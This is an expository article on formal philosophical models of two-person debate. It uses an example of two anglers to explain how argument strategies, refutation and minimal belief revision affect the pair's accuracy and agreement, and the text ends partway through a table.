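# Debate between two reasoners: how their argument strategies affect accuracy and agreement

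## What a model of debate measures

A formal model of debate is a mathematical or computer description of people who hold opinions, exchange arguments, and change their opinions when an argument forces them to. Philosophers build such models to study how arguing affects the debaters' beliefs. This question belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things together. The effect depends largely on each debater's strategy, a fixed rule for choosing which premises to start from and which conclusions to argue for.

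Two models are central to this subject. *Debate Dynamics* (Betz, 2013) simulates controversies among artificial debaters to test whether argument overcomes disagreement and whether it brings opponents closer to the truth. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) adapts that framework to a pair of debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. It examines which strategies they would choose and how those choices affect the pair's accuracy.

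In a simple example, two anglers, Red and Blue, argue about three propositions: that the paper mill discharges waste into their river, that the river holds fewer trout than it did ten years ago, and that its summer water has grown warmer. All three are true, though neither angler knows it. Red denies them all. Blue accepts that there are fewer trout and that the water is warmer, but denies that the mill discharges waste. After the debate, we can measure whether the two hold more true beliefs than before, and whether they agree.

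These questions can have opposite answers. If Red wears Blue down until Blue denies everything too, they agree on all three propositions and are wrong about each. If Red concedes only the mill and Blue's opinions stay the same, Red gains a true belief, but the anglers now disagree about all three propositions, since the mill was the only thing they had agreed on. Agreement depends only on whether the anglers' opinions match each other, not on whether they are true of the river.

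### Arguing for truth and arguing to settle a difference

Chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case that open argument helps people find the truth. Mill held that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". Experience alone is not enough, because people need discussion to interpret it. He therefore opposed silencing any opinion. If the opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to correct an error, and even if it is false, those who hold the true opinion lose the firmer grasp of it they would gain by defending it. Mill thought that the dissenting and accepted opinions most often each contain part of the truth, and that people can find the missing part only by letting the two compete.

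The anglers fit that last case badly. Blue has two true beliefs to share with Red, who has none that Blue lacks. Both are wrong about the mill, so pooling what they already believe could not correct that error. Some argument would have to change an opinion they share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) points out that people tend to ignore arguments against their entrenched beliefs or discredit whoever made them. Most people are also poor at spotting fallacies that favour their own side, so exchanging arguments can make their beliefs less accurate. Mill's claim is therefore better read as describing what argument can do when people respond to it properly, which is roughly what the formal models assume.

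Other theorists think argument serves a different purpose. Pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, holds that people argue to resolve a difference of opinion on the basis of the better argument. The theory sets out ten rules for doing so, which its adherents call the Ten Commandments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a view centred on agreement need not assume that argument leads to truth. Its goal may instead be coordination, since people who have to act together need to bring their beliefs and intentions into line. For example, two anglers who want to send the council a joint letter have to agree on what it says about the river, whether or not that is true.

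Critics find this too easy to satisfy. Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, takes up their favourite example, a group of gamblers who agree that the next toss will be tails because they all believe tails is due after a run of heads. Every gambler is sincere and accepts the form of inference, yet their agreement is no evidence about the coin. Botting grants that a single discussion can end in a shared error, but denies that this refutes the theory. Botting argues that a long series of discussions under the rules works like the method of conjecture and refutation that Karl Popper described for science. People put claims forward, try hard to refute them, and withdraw those that conflict with other things they accept. They also bring existing knowledge to each discussion. The gamblers remember tosses they predicted wrongly, and may also believe that nothing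 about the last toss could cause the result of the next.

This defence of gamblers is reasonable, but it relies on further coin tosses to correct them from outside the argument. Botting's case is weaker where no such test occurs, because people could then agree on a falsehood for a long time without breaking a rule. A model in which debaters only argue has no such test. Handfield and colleagues instead connect argument to truth by assuming, in their basic model, that nobody can make an argument that rules out the true set of opinions. The gamblers' kind of mistake therefore cannot occur in that model, and any success the debaters have in finding the truth depends partly on this assumption, which Handfield and colleagues later relax.

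### Position, accuracy and agreement

A position is a complete set of opinions, one "true" or "false" for each proposition under debate. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and list the anglers' propositions in the order mill, trout, water, then Red's position is 000, Blue's is 011, and the true position is 111. Each extra proposition doubles the number of possible positions, so three propositions allow eight and *n* allow 2ⁿ.

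Handfield and colleagues always write the truth as a string of 1s. This loses no generality, since one can replace any false proposition with its negation before the debate starts. The notation cannot represent people who have no opinion, so Blue cannot be undecided about the mill.

Collective accuracy is the share of true beliefs, averaged over the two debaters. If Red holds *r* true beliefs and Blue holds *b*, then

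collective accuracy = ½ (*r*/*n* + *b*/*n*).

Red has none out of three and Blue has two out of three, so the pair scores ½ (0 + 2/3) = 1/3. An impartial observer who cared only about the total number of true beliefs would want this score to be as high as possible.

Agreement is the share of propositions on which the two debaters hold the same opinion, whether or not it is true. Some papers call it consensus. If the debaters differ on *d* propositions,

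agreement = 1 − *d*/*n*.

The strings 000 and 011 match in the first position and differ in the other two, which gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The anglers agree only about the mill, and they are wrong about it.

Here are several ways the evening might end, with the starting point in the first row.

| Outcome | Red | Blue | Collective accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 000 | 011 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
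| Blue adopts Red's position | 000 | 000 | 0 | 1 |
| Red adopts Blue's position | 011 | 011 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Red concedes only the mill | 100 | 011 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both accept all three | 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 |

The two measures are not wholly independent, though, and a little algebra shows how far they can drift apart. Let *s* be the share of propositions on which both debaters are right and *t* the share on which both are wrong. On all the others they disagree, and since a proposition is either true or false, exactly one of them is right. So

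collective accuracy = *s* + ½ (1 − *s* − *t*) = ½ + ½ (*s* − *t*),

agreement = *s* + *t*.

A pair therefore rises above 1/2 in accuracy only when its shared truths outnumber its shared errors. Two people who disagree about everything score exactly 1/2, no matter who is right about which proposition. High accuracy also requires agreement. A pair with an accuracy of 0.9, for example, must agree on at least 80 per cent of the propositions, but a pair that agrees on 80 per cent could have an accuracy anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Strategies that reliably lead both debaters to the truth will therefore also end their disagreement, but a strategy can be good at ending disagreement without leading them to the truth.

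When accuracy is in the middle of its range, it is a poor guide to agreement. Handfield and colleagues illustrate their model with a debate over three propositions that leaves Red with two true beliefs and Blue with one. Three of their six beliefs are true, so their accuracy is 1/2. They agree on two of the three propositions if Red shares Blue's true belief, and on none otherwise.

Both measures are coarse. Every proposition has equal weight, so a mistake about the mill counts as much as a mistake about the water temperature, even if the mill is the only one the anglers could do anything about. Each belief is either right or wrong, with no credit for a near miss and no record of how confidently anyone holds it. Agreement, in particular, falls short of what the pragma-dialecticians want. Botting would rather see a well-tested argument end unresolved than see people agree on something they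 never tested, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst remark that agreement is trivially easy to maximise, since one party can always give in. The second and third rows of the table have the same perfect agreement score, which would be the same whether Blue had persuaded Red with good arguments or Red had given in out of tiredness.

### The score before anyone speaks

In the two-debater model, each debater starts from a random position, drawn independently of the other's, with all positions equally likely. Each debater therefore has an even chance of being right on any given proposition, and expected collective accuracy is 1/2.

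Agreement also starts at 1/2. The two debaters match on a proposition if both hold it true or both hold it false, and each case has probability 1/4. Neither starting value depends on how many propositions are under debate.

These are averages, and individual pairs vary widely around them. Three propositions allow 8 × 8 = 64 equally likely pairs of starting positions. The debaters start in complete agreement in eight of these pairs, and in only one of those eight are both right about all three propositions. Red and Blue started with 1/3 on each measure, which is worse than most pairs.

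The baseline for any result is therefore 1/2, not zero. Two debaters who don't speak to each other keep an expected accuracy of 1/2, so a pair of strategies that averages 0.6 improves on silence by only 0.1. An average below 1/2 would mean that debating made the debaters less accurate.

The baseline comes from the random start, and real debaters don't start that way. If each debater were right about any proposition with probability 0.8, still independently of the other, expected accuracy would start at 0.8 and expected agreement at 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People who read the same newspapers will share errors as well as truths, which raises their initial agreement without making them more accurate. The random start allows a fair comparison of strategies, since every pair of strategies faces the same mixture of starting positions, but it would be a poor way to predict how well informed two real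 people will be after a debate.

### Debate without a judge

The measures so far depend only on what the debaters themselves come to believe. But much debate is meant for an audience. Lawyers in a jury trial try to persuade the jury, not each other. Candidates in an election debate speak to the voters. Kock, whose *Deliberative Rhetoric* draws on studies of political debates in Denmark and the European Union, thinks candidates should serve voters better by acquainting them with each side's positions and reasons. Researchers have also had pairs of AI systems argue opposite sides of a factual claim before a human judge, then checked whether the judge got the answer right.

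A debate held for a judge can succeed even if neither debater learns anything. Suppose a third angler, who at first denies all three propositions, listens to Red and Blue all evening and works out from the weak points in both sides' arguments that all three are true. By the judge's standard the debate was perfect, but if neither Red nor Blue has changed position, their accuracy and agreement are both still 1/3. Their failure to agree wouldn't count against the debate either, since a judge may well learn more from two people who keep opposing each other than from two who settle early.

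In the two-debater model, only Red and Blue hear the arguments. Neither accuracy nor agreement can improve unless at least one debater changes their mind.

Mill expected little from the people in that situation. Near the end of the chapter, *On Liberty* concedes that free discussion often makes sectarian opinion worse, because partisans reject a truth all the more violently when it comes from an opponent. The benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". The formal models include only the debaters, and these are much calmer than Mill's partisans. They may be reluctant to change position, but they give it up once an accepted argument rules it out. Mill's partisans would have refused to do so, which means that a pair of strategies that leads the models' debaters to the truth is no evidence against his pessimism about partisans.

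## How one argument forces a change of mind

In the two-debater model, an argument can change a debater's mind only by ruling out a combination of opinions. For example, anyone who accepts the step from "the mill discharges waste" and "there are fewer trout" to "the water is warmer" can no longer believe the first two and deny the third. A debater who holds that combination must change at least one of the three opinions, but the argument doesn't establish that any of them is true.

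### One turn

Each turn starts with a random draw that decides whether Red or Blue gets to speak, with equal probability. The speaker makes an argument with two premises and one conclusion, each of which is a proposition under debate or its negation. If the speaker's strategy allows several arguments, a second random draw picks one. If it allows none, the speaker passes.

An argument rules out every position in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. The argument from the mill and the trout to the water therefore rules out 110. The other seven positions remain tenable, meaning that no argument so far has ruled them out. With three propositions, an argument rules out exactly one of the eight positions, because "both premises true, conclusion false" settles all three opinions. With *n* propositions, it leaves *n* − 3 opinions open, so it rules out 2ⁿ⁻³ of the 2ⁿ positions,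 which is always one eighth. For example, it rules out 2 of 16 positions with four propositions and 128 of 1,024 with ten.

Arguments that sound different can rule out the same position. Suppose Red argues that there are fewer trout and the water is warmer, so the mill discharges waste. This rules out Blue's position, 011. So does the argument that the mill discharges nothing and there are fewer trout, so the water is no warmer. Blue might hear the first as a case against the mill and the second as a reason to distrust the thermometer, but Handfield and colleagues count them as one argument because they exclude the same combination. Counted this way, there are 8*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 distinct arguments for *n* propositions, which is eight for three propositions and 32 for four.

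Once an argument rules out a position in the model, that position stays ruled out. Everyday reasoning is often less final, since a good inference can fail when we learn more. For example, waste from a mill may normally harm trout, but not if it turns out to be clean water. The model leaves out such reasoning for simplicity.

If nobody holds the position that an argument removes, nobody changes their mind. If a debater does hold it, the argument refutes that debater, who moves to the nearest tenable position. The measure of nearness is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two positions differ:

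distance(**p**, **q**) = |*p*₁ − *q*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *q*ₙ|.

Red's 000 and Blue's 011 are thus at distance 2. When several tenable positions are equally near, the debater moves to one of them at random. This random choice can break up an agreement. If both anglers hold 011 and an argument refutes it while every other position is tenable, each moves to 111, 001 or 010, and they choose different positions two times out of three. When they do, agreement drops from 1 to 1/3, because any two of those positions differ on two of the three propositions.

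Handfield and colleagues work through a turn from later in a debate. In the river example, this means that earlier arguments have ruled out 000, 001 and 101, Red has reached the true position 111, and Blue still holds 011. Given the strategies in their example, Red has no argument to make, and Blue's only available argument refutes Blue's own position. If the draw picks Red, nothing happens. If it picks Blue, Blue has to leave 011. Of the three positions at distance 1, 001 is already ruled out, so Blue moves to 010 or 111 with equal probability. Blue therefore has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of reaching the truth on this turn, and the same chance of moving to 010 and losing a true belief about the water.

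### The special sense of "valid"

In the two-debater model, an argument is valid if it is well-formed and does not rule out the true position. It is well-formed as long as no proposition occurs in it twice, whether affirmed or denied. Logicians use "valid" differently, for an argument whose premises, if true, would guarantee a true conclusion. None of the anglers' arguments is valid in that sense, because the mill, the trout and the water temperature are logically independent of one another.

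This is a weak requirement. When the truth is 111, seven of the eight distinct arguments about the river are valid. The exception has two true premises and a false conclusion, as in "the mill discharges waste and there are fewer trout, so the water is no warmer". An argument can be valid even if both its premises and its conclusion are false. For example, "the mill discharges nothing and there are as many trout as ever, so the water is no warmer" is valid because it removes only 001, which is a false position.

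The debaters cannot check validity because they don't know which position is true. The modeller imposes the restriction instead. Real anglers would have to judge validity from evidence, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, studies models descended from Betz's that weaken the restriction. At least one position must survive all the arguments, but it can be any position. Debaters in these models also accept every inference and disagree only about premises and conclusions. Kopecky defends this by pointing out that many ordinary arguments leave a premise unspoken. Someone who has seen many yellow ducks on a pond and concludes that all the ducks there are yellow is assuming that the unseen ducks resemble the seen ones. Once we state that assumption, the conclusion follows, and any remaining doubt is about a premise.

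The same repair works for the anglers. The step from the mill and the trout to warmer water might depend on the unstated premise that the mill's waste is hot. A listener who doubts that premise should then be able to reject the argument, but can't in the two-debater model, because the premise is not one of the propositions under debate.

### How a debate ends

Debates can end for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as nightfall or somebody having to go home. The continuation probability, δ, accounts for all such interruptions and is the chance that the debate goes on after each turn. A debate also ends if the arguments have removed every false position, which leaves both debaters at the truth. Or it may reach a deadlock, where neither debater's strategy allows a new argument although several positions remain tenable. A deadlock can make a disagreement permanent, but some deadlocks are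 harmless. For example, if both anglers have reached 111 and their strategies only let them argue against their own positions, the debate stops, but neither has an error left to correct.

In the formulas of Handfield and colleagues, a debate lasts exactly *t* turns with probability (1 − δ)δᵗ, so its mean length is

δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.8, the value they use for their main examples, this gives four turns. At 0.5 it gives one, and at 0.9 it gives nine. The formulas apply the same chance before the opening turn, so at δ = 0.8 one debate in five is over before anyone speaks. (Their supplement once describes δ as the probability that the debate ends. The calculations treat it as the probability of continuing, and the results make sense only on that reading.)

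The average of four turns includes those on which the speaker passes or repeats an old argument, so the average number of new arguments is lower. With three propositions, removing all seven false positions takes at least seven turns, and a debate at δ = 0.8 lasts that long with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. Most debates at this δ therefore stop while some false positions are still tenable, and how much truth the debaters have found by then depends on which positions the refutations have moved them to.

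### What the first refutation does

Suppose an argument refutes a debater's position while all other positions are still tenable. Three positions lie at distance 1, one for each opinion the debater could change, and each is equally likely.

Red starts at 000, so any change corrects a mistake and leaves Red with one true belief. Blue starts at 011 and has a one in three chance of correcting the mistake about the mill, and a two in three chance of giving up a true belief and keeping the mistake. Blue's expected number of true beliefs is therefore ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1 = 5/3, down from two. For a debater who starts with one true belief, the expected number is ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 2 = 4/3, which is a gain, but a smaller one than Red's.

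| True beliefs before | Positions of this kind | Expected true beliefs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4/3 | +1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/3 | −1/3 |

So a debater who was nearly right becomes less accurate, on average, after correctly accepting a valid argument. The argument shows that the combination 011 is wrong but not which of its three parts is wrong, and two of them are correct.

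A debater who is equally likely to hold any of the seven false positions has on average (0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2)/7 = 9/7 true beliefs before the refutation and (1 + 3 × 4/3 + 3 × 5/3)/7 = 10/7 after it. Changing one opinion therefore gains the debater an average of one seventh of a true belief. This gain comes entirely from the ban on arguments against the truth. If an argument could also refute a debater at 111, that debater would go from three true beliefs to two, and the average over all eight positions would be 3/2 both before and after.

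In a debate about ten propositions, an argument still mentions only three, and the smallest change that resolves the conflict is to change one of those three opinions. The debater again gains one seventh of a correct belief on average, but because there are now ten beliefs, accuracy rises by only 1/70.

These averages assume that the debaters began by guessing. If each of a debater's three opinions instead has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, then refuting a false position lowers the expected number of true beliefs from about 1.77 to about 1.59. This happens because a well-informed debater with a false position usually has only one mistake to correct, and a first refutation is more likely to make the debater replace a true opinion than correct the mistake.

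### Why later refutations do better

A debater cannot return to a refuted position, so a random walk gradually turns into progress. Suppose Red starts at 000 and each argument refutes only the position Red holds at the time.

The first argument sends Red to a position with one true belief, say 100. When the next argument refutes 100, Red cannot return to 000 and must move to 110 or 101, which both contain two true beliefs. From 110, a third argument sends Red to either 111 or 010, with equal probability. If Red lands on 010, 000 and 110 have both been refuted, so Red can only move to 011 next. From there, Red again has an even chance of reaching the truth. Otherwise, Red goes through 001 and 101 and arrives at 111 after the seventh argument, having held every possible position.

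| Arguments against Red's position | Expected true beliefs | Chance that Red has reached the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 5/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 5/2 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 11/4 | 3/4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |

On average, Red changes an opinion 4.5 times to correct three mistakes. The same calculation for a debater who starts at any of the seven false positions gives an expected 10/7 true beliefs after one such argument, 12/7 after two, and 2 after three. The second and third arguments each add twice as many expected true beliefs as the first, partly because no valid argument can move a debater who has reached 111.

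Arguments against positions that nobody holds can also help. At the start of the debate, Blue loses an average of a third of a true belief when refuted at 011. If an earlier argument has removed 001, as in the example from Handfield and colleagues, Blue keeps two true beliefs on average. If 010 has also been removed, Blue moves to 111. But removing positions can also do harm. A debater refuted at 100 would normally have two chances in three of improving, by moving to 110 or 101. If both of those have been removed and 000 is still tenable, the refutation moves the debater to 000, which has no true beliefs.

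### Should debaters change as little as possible?

The calculations all depend on the rule that a refuted debater moves to the nearest tenable position. Handfield and colleagues defend this rule by contrasting refutation with positive evidence. Someone who changes their mind because evidence favours a new theory has reason to think the new theory is better. A refuted debater knows only that the old position was wrong and cannot tell which remaining position is closest to the truth. They argue that it is therefore rational to revise reluctantly, since any revision might make things worse.

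An obvious alternative to the nearest-position rule is to respond to a first refutation by jumping to any of the seven remaining positions at random. Averaged over the seven false positions, a debater who jumps ends up with 75/49 true beliefs, or about 1.53, compared with 1.43 under the nearest-position rule. So uncertainty about where the truth lies does not by itself make small changes more accurate. But the jumper changes more opinions, 12/7 on average instead of one, and the gain per changed opinion is one seventh of a true belief in both cases. Debaters who dislike changing their minds can therefore stay close to their original position and gain just as much truth per change.

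People who are mostly right stay more accurate by staying close to their current beliefs. Blue, who has two true beliefs, expects to keep 5/3 by making the smallest change but only 10/7 by jumping. The well-informed debater whose average fell to 1.59 would have fallen to 1.46 if they had jumped. This argument for staying close applies better to such people than to the model's debaters, who start from random opinions.

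Kopecky argues against jumping to a distant position in response to a single argument. A debater's position already reflects earlier arguments, and more arguments will follow, so such a jump would give one argument far more influence than the others. This reasoning is persuasive for a debater who has been through a long exchange, but it gives no reason for caution at the first refutation, when there are no earlier arguments to take into account.

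The rule also has a precedent in the formal study of belief revision. Dalal's 1988 method, described in *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021), takes the positions compatible with some new information and selects those at the smallest Hamming distance from the old beliefs. According to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), the method satisfies the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions for rational belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. But when several positions tie for nearest, Dalal's method keeps them all. It would leave Blue undecided between 111, 001 and 010, whereas the two-debater model doesn't allow indecision, so Blue must pick one and believe it.

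Handfield and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) describes a "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible" when experience conflicts with what we believe. But he did not measure disturbance by counting opinions. He thought we would give up a belief about the brick houses on Elm Street before a law of physics, because much less depends on that belief. He also held that people can keep any statement if they adjust enough of the others, and that the logical connections between statements are themselves open to revision. On this view, Blue could keep 011 by rejecting Red's inference, but the model forbids this. Quine's essay supports the preference for small changes, but not the assumption that an accepted argument can't later be rejected.

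Experiments suggest that people use this freedom. *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) opens with an example. You believe that a colleague stays at a particular hotel whenever she is in New York and the Rangers are playing at home. You also believe that both conditions hold this weekend, but the hotel tells you she isn't there. You could doubt either condition, or you could drop the rule that connects them to the hotel. When 35 students faced problems of this form, they dropped the rule in 82 per cent of their choices.

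That rule has the same form as an argument in the model, two premises and a conclusion, but the model's debaters cannot drop it. The experiment does not test debate directly, because the students had accepted the rule from the start and a new fact contradicted it, whereas in a debate the inference is new and comes from an opponent. People would probably give up an opponent's inference at least as readily. If a listener did so, the argument would not rule out any positions for that listener, and the two debaters would no longer share one set of tenable positions.

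Elio and Pelletier also tested the nearest-position rule. In one problem, people first learned that three statements were all true, and then that either only the first was false or only the first was true. In the report's notation, this ruled out 111 and left 011 and 100. Dalal's method gives 011, which changes one opinion instead of two. Of 43 people, 21 per cent chose 011 and 7 per cent chose 100, so the smaller change was more popular among those who settled on a single position. But 46 per cent called all three statements uncertain. In each of the experiment's six problems, no more than 21 per cent of people chose the answer that Dalal's method gives.

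People may also change more opinions than they need to. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with about 60 participants each, in which 83, 86 and 67 per cent of the revisions were "non-minimal". The two higher figures are weak evidence against the nearest-position rule, because "non-minimal" in those studies mostly meant changing a general rule instead of a particular fact, which might still be a single change. In the study with the 67 per cent figure, the researchers counted changes. Participants made 2.14 on average in its simplest problems, where one would have restored consistency.

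These participants were not necessarily careless. The problem listed several instances of a general rule, and they had received an explanation of why that rule might fail, such as that people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when worried. Someone who accepts the explanation has reason to doubt all the instances, just as an angler who discovers that the thermometer was broken will reconsider every reading it gave. In the two-debater model, the propositions are logically independent and no debater holds one opinion because of another, so a refutation never gives anyone a reason to revise several opinions at once.

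## The seventeen strategies and whose mind each can change

In the two-debater model, the arguments a strategy allows depend only on the debaters' current positions, not on what either said earlier. As those positions change, the same strategy produces different arguments.

A strategy has one rule for choosing premises and one for choosing the conclusion. Handfield and colleagues write S for the speaker ("self") and O for the other debater, with + for statements that person accepts and - for statements that person rejects. The premise rule comes first, so S+O- means arguing from premises the speaker accepts to a conclusion the other debater rejects. Denials count as statements too, so Red, who doesn't believe the water has warmed, accepts "the water is no warmer" and rejects "the water is warmer".

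S- requires the speaker to reject at least one premise, but not necessarily both. Suppose Red's premises concern the mill and the trout. Red can affirm or deny each, which gives four combinations. S+ allows only "the mill discharges nothing" with "there are as many trout as ever", and S- allows the other three. An S- speaker can therefore grant one premise they reject for the sake of argument and combine it with one they believe. The conclusion is always one statement, so a minus sign there means that the person rejects it.

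Pairing each of four rules for premises with each of four rules for conclusions gives sixteen strategies. The seventeenth, Exit, is refusing to debate. Handfield and colleagues sort the strategies into four groups.

| Group | Strategies | Whom the arguments can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | S+S-, O+O- | Always the debater whose opinions they use, unless that debater holds the true position |
| Conservative | S+S+, S-S-, S-S+, O+O+, O-O-, O-O+ | Never the debater whose opinions they use, but sometimes the other one |
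| Compromising | S+O+, S+O-, S-O-, O+S+, O+S-, O-S- | One debater or both, depending on where the two disagree |
| Refusenik | S-O+, O-S+, Exit | Nobody |

(The table in their supplement prints O-O+ twice. One of the two entries has the description "Self-reject, Self-accept" and should read S-S+.)

### Strategies that use one debater's opinions

An argument refutes a debater only if that debater accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Someone who rejects a premise can ignore the argument, even if they also reject its conclusion. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, gives an example in which one debater accepts propositions A and B and rejects C, while an opponent rejects A and B and accepts C. The debater argues from A and B that C is false. The opponent doesn't have to give up C, because the opponent rejects both premises.

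With three propositions and two premises, each strategy's argument removes exactly one position. Let **s** be the speaker's position and **o** the other debater's. If the conclusion is about proposition *k*, the removed position matches the premises on the other two propositions and contradicts the conclusion on *k*.

Under S+S-, the premises match **s**, and the conclusion is the opposite of what the speaker thinks about *k*. The argument removes the position that accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, which is **s** itself. Red, at 000, might say, "I don't think the mill discharges anything or that the water is warmer, but that suggests there are fewer trout, which I've always denied." Red accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, so Red has to move.

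The same reasoning shows that O+O- removes **o**. Red might tell Blue, "You think the mill discharges nothing and there are fewer trout, so you can't also think the water is warmer." If both anglers hold the same position, either kind of bold argument refutes them both.

A bold strategy leaves no argument to make once the debater it targets reaches the truth, because the only argument it allows would rule out the true position. For example, an S+S- speaker at 111 passes on every turn, even if the other debater is wrong about everything.

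S+S+ is the familiar practice of giving reasons for one's own opinion: "The mill discharges nothing and the water is no warmer, so of course there are as many trout as ever." The premises and the conclusion all match **s**, so the argument removes a position that differs from **s** only on proposition *k*. S+S+ can therefore remove only the three positions one step from the speaker's own, and it can refute the other debater only when the two disagree about exactly one proposition. For Red, the three positions are 100, 010 and 001. Blue is at 011, so no S+S+ argument from Red can change Blue's mind.

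The other conservative strategies that use the speaker's opinions can remove positions further from the speaker's own. An S-S- argument removes a position that matches the speaker's opinion on *k* but differs on at least one of the other two propositions, so it is at distance 1 or 2 from **s**. An S-S+ argument removes a position that differs on *k* as well, at distance 2 or 3. Red could say, "Even if the water is warmer, the mill discharges nothing, so there are as many trout as ever." This is S-S+, because Red rejects the claim about the water. Blue accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, so the argument refutes Blue's position, even though Handfield and colleagues call the strategy conservative.

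O+O+, O-O- and O-O+ follow the same pattern, applied to the other debater's position. They can refute the speaker but never the other debater. In an O+O+ argument, for instance, Red offers Blue extra support for something Blue already believes. If Red disagrees with Blue only on that point, Red has to change position.

A strategy that uses only the speaker's opinions does not depend on the other debater's position. The first S+S+, S-S- or S-S+ argument removes one of eight positions, and the other debater is equally likely to hold any of them, so the argument has a 1/8 chance of refuting that debater.

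The distances apply only to debates about three propositions. With more propositions, each argument removes several positions at once, some of them far from the speaker's own, but the condition for refuting someone stays the same. For example, an S+S+ argument can refute people who share the speaker's two premises and reject the conclusion, even if they disagree with the speaker about many other matters.

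### Strategies that combine both debaters' opinions

When the premises come from one debater and the conclusion from the other, the result depends on whether the debaters agree about proposition *k*. The removed position, **r**, matches the premises on the other two propositions, and its value on *k* is as follows.

- S+O+: **r** matches **s**, except that *r*ₖ = 1 − *o*ₖ.
- O+S+: **r** matches **o**, except that *r*ₖ = 1 − *s*ₖ.
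- S+O-: **r** matches **s**, except that *r*ₖ = *o*ₖ.
- O+S-: **r** matches **o**, except that *r*ₖ = *s*ₖ.

Under S+O+, if the debaters disagree about *k*, the speaker's own opinion is the opposite of the other debater's. The removed position is then **s**, and the speaker has to change position. If they agree about *k*, the removed position differs from **s** only on *k*, so neither debater holds it. The same reasoning applies to the other three strategies.

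| Strategy | If the debaters disagree about the conclusion's proposition | If they agree about it |
|---|---|---|
| S+O+ | Refutes the speaker | Removes a neighbour of the speaker's position |
| O+S+ | Refutes the other debater | Removes a neighbour of the other debater's position |
| S+O- | Removes a neighbour of the speaker's position | Refutes the speaker |
| O+S- | Removes a neighbour of the other debater's position | Refutes the other debater |

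O+S+ is ordinary persuasion. Red might say, "You accept that the mill discharges nothing and the water is warmer, so you should agree with me that there are as many trout as ever." Blue then has to change position. S+O+ is closer to a concession. Red might say, "Given what I think about the mill and the water, you seem to be right about the trout." Red accepts the premises but has been denying the conclusion, so Red has to change position. If Red argues from the trout and the water that the mill discharges nothing, which both anglers already believe, the argument removes only 100 and neither changes position.

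S+O- does the reverse. Suppose Red reasons that there are as many trout as ever and the water is no warmer, so the mill must be discharging waste. Neither angler believes the conclusion, but Red accepts the premises, so Red has to change position. Red has used a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits beliefs by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from them, against Red's own beliefs. When Red uses S+O- to attack Blue's opinion about the trout, Red already believes the conclusion. The argument removes 010, and neither angler changes position.

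The worked turn where Blue had only one argument to make was a case of S+O-. Blue was at 011 and Red at 111, so they agreed about the trout and the water. An S+O- argument about either would have refuted Blue. An argument about the mill would have removed the truth, 111, so the model didn't allow it.

O+S- uses the *reductio* against the other debater: "You think there are fewer trout and the water is warmer. That would mean the mill discharges waste, and neither of us believes that."

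An exception occurs when the debaters differ only about proposition *k*. The neighbouring position that S+O- removes is then the one the other debater holds, so the other debater has to move. Under O+S-, the speaker has to move instead. S+O+ never refutes the other debater, and O+S+ never refutes the speaker, because the neighbouring position each removes contains an opinion on *k* that both debaters reject.

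The remaining compromising strategies are S-O- and O-S-. An S-O- speaker rejects at least one premise, so the argument can't change the speaker's mind. The other debater rejects the conclusion and has to change their mind if they accept both premises. For example, Red might say, "Suppose the water is warmer, though I doubt it. The mill still discharges nothing, so you must be wrong about the trout." With O-S-, the argument can't change the other debater's mind, but the speaker may have to change theirs.

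So the group names are only a rough guide to which debater bears the risk. S+O+, O+S+, S-O- and O-S- are all compromising strategies, but each leaves one debater with no risk, just as a conservative strategy does.

### Refuseniks and Exit

In S-O+, the speaker rejects a premise of each argument and the other debater accepts its conclusion. In O-S+, the roles are reversed. Under either strategy, neither debater accepts all the premises while rejecting the conclusion, so neither ever has to change their mind, however many propositions are under debate.

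For example, Red might make an S-O+ argument by saying, "If the mill discharged waste and the water were warmer, then you'd be right about the trout." Red believes neither premise, and Blue already believes the conclusion. For O-S+, Red might say, "If you accepted that the mill discharges nothing and the water is no warmer, you'd see that there are as many trout as ever." Blue can reply that the water is warmer.

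Either strategy can still, in time, remove every false position that neither debater holds, as long as the debaters disagree about something. Red and Blue would be left with 000, 011 and 111. Any argument that then refuted Blue would move Blue directly to the truth. A refusenik's arguments can thus help another debater's refutation lead to the truth, but two refuseniks will never change each other's minds.

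Exit has no such side effect. If either debater chooses it, the debate ends before anyone speaks, and both keep their starting positions, however good the arguments they could have made. An S-O+ speaker, by contrast, still has to listen and may be refuted on the other debater's turn. Debaters in the model can't change strategy partway through, so they can choose Exit only at the start. Handfield and colleagues use it to represent reasons for avoiding debate that are unrelated to finding the truth.

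The next table lists every false position that Red, at 000, could remove by speaking first to Blue, at 011. Red is equally likely to choose each of the distinct arguments available.

| Red's strategy | Positions Red could remove | Chance that the argument refutes someone |
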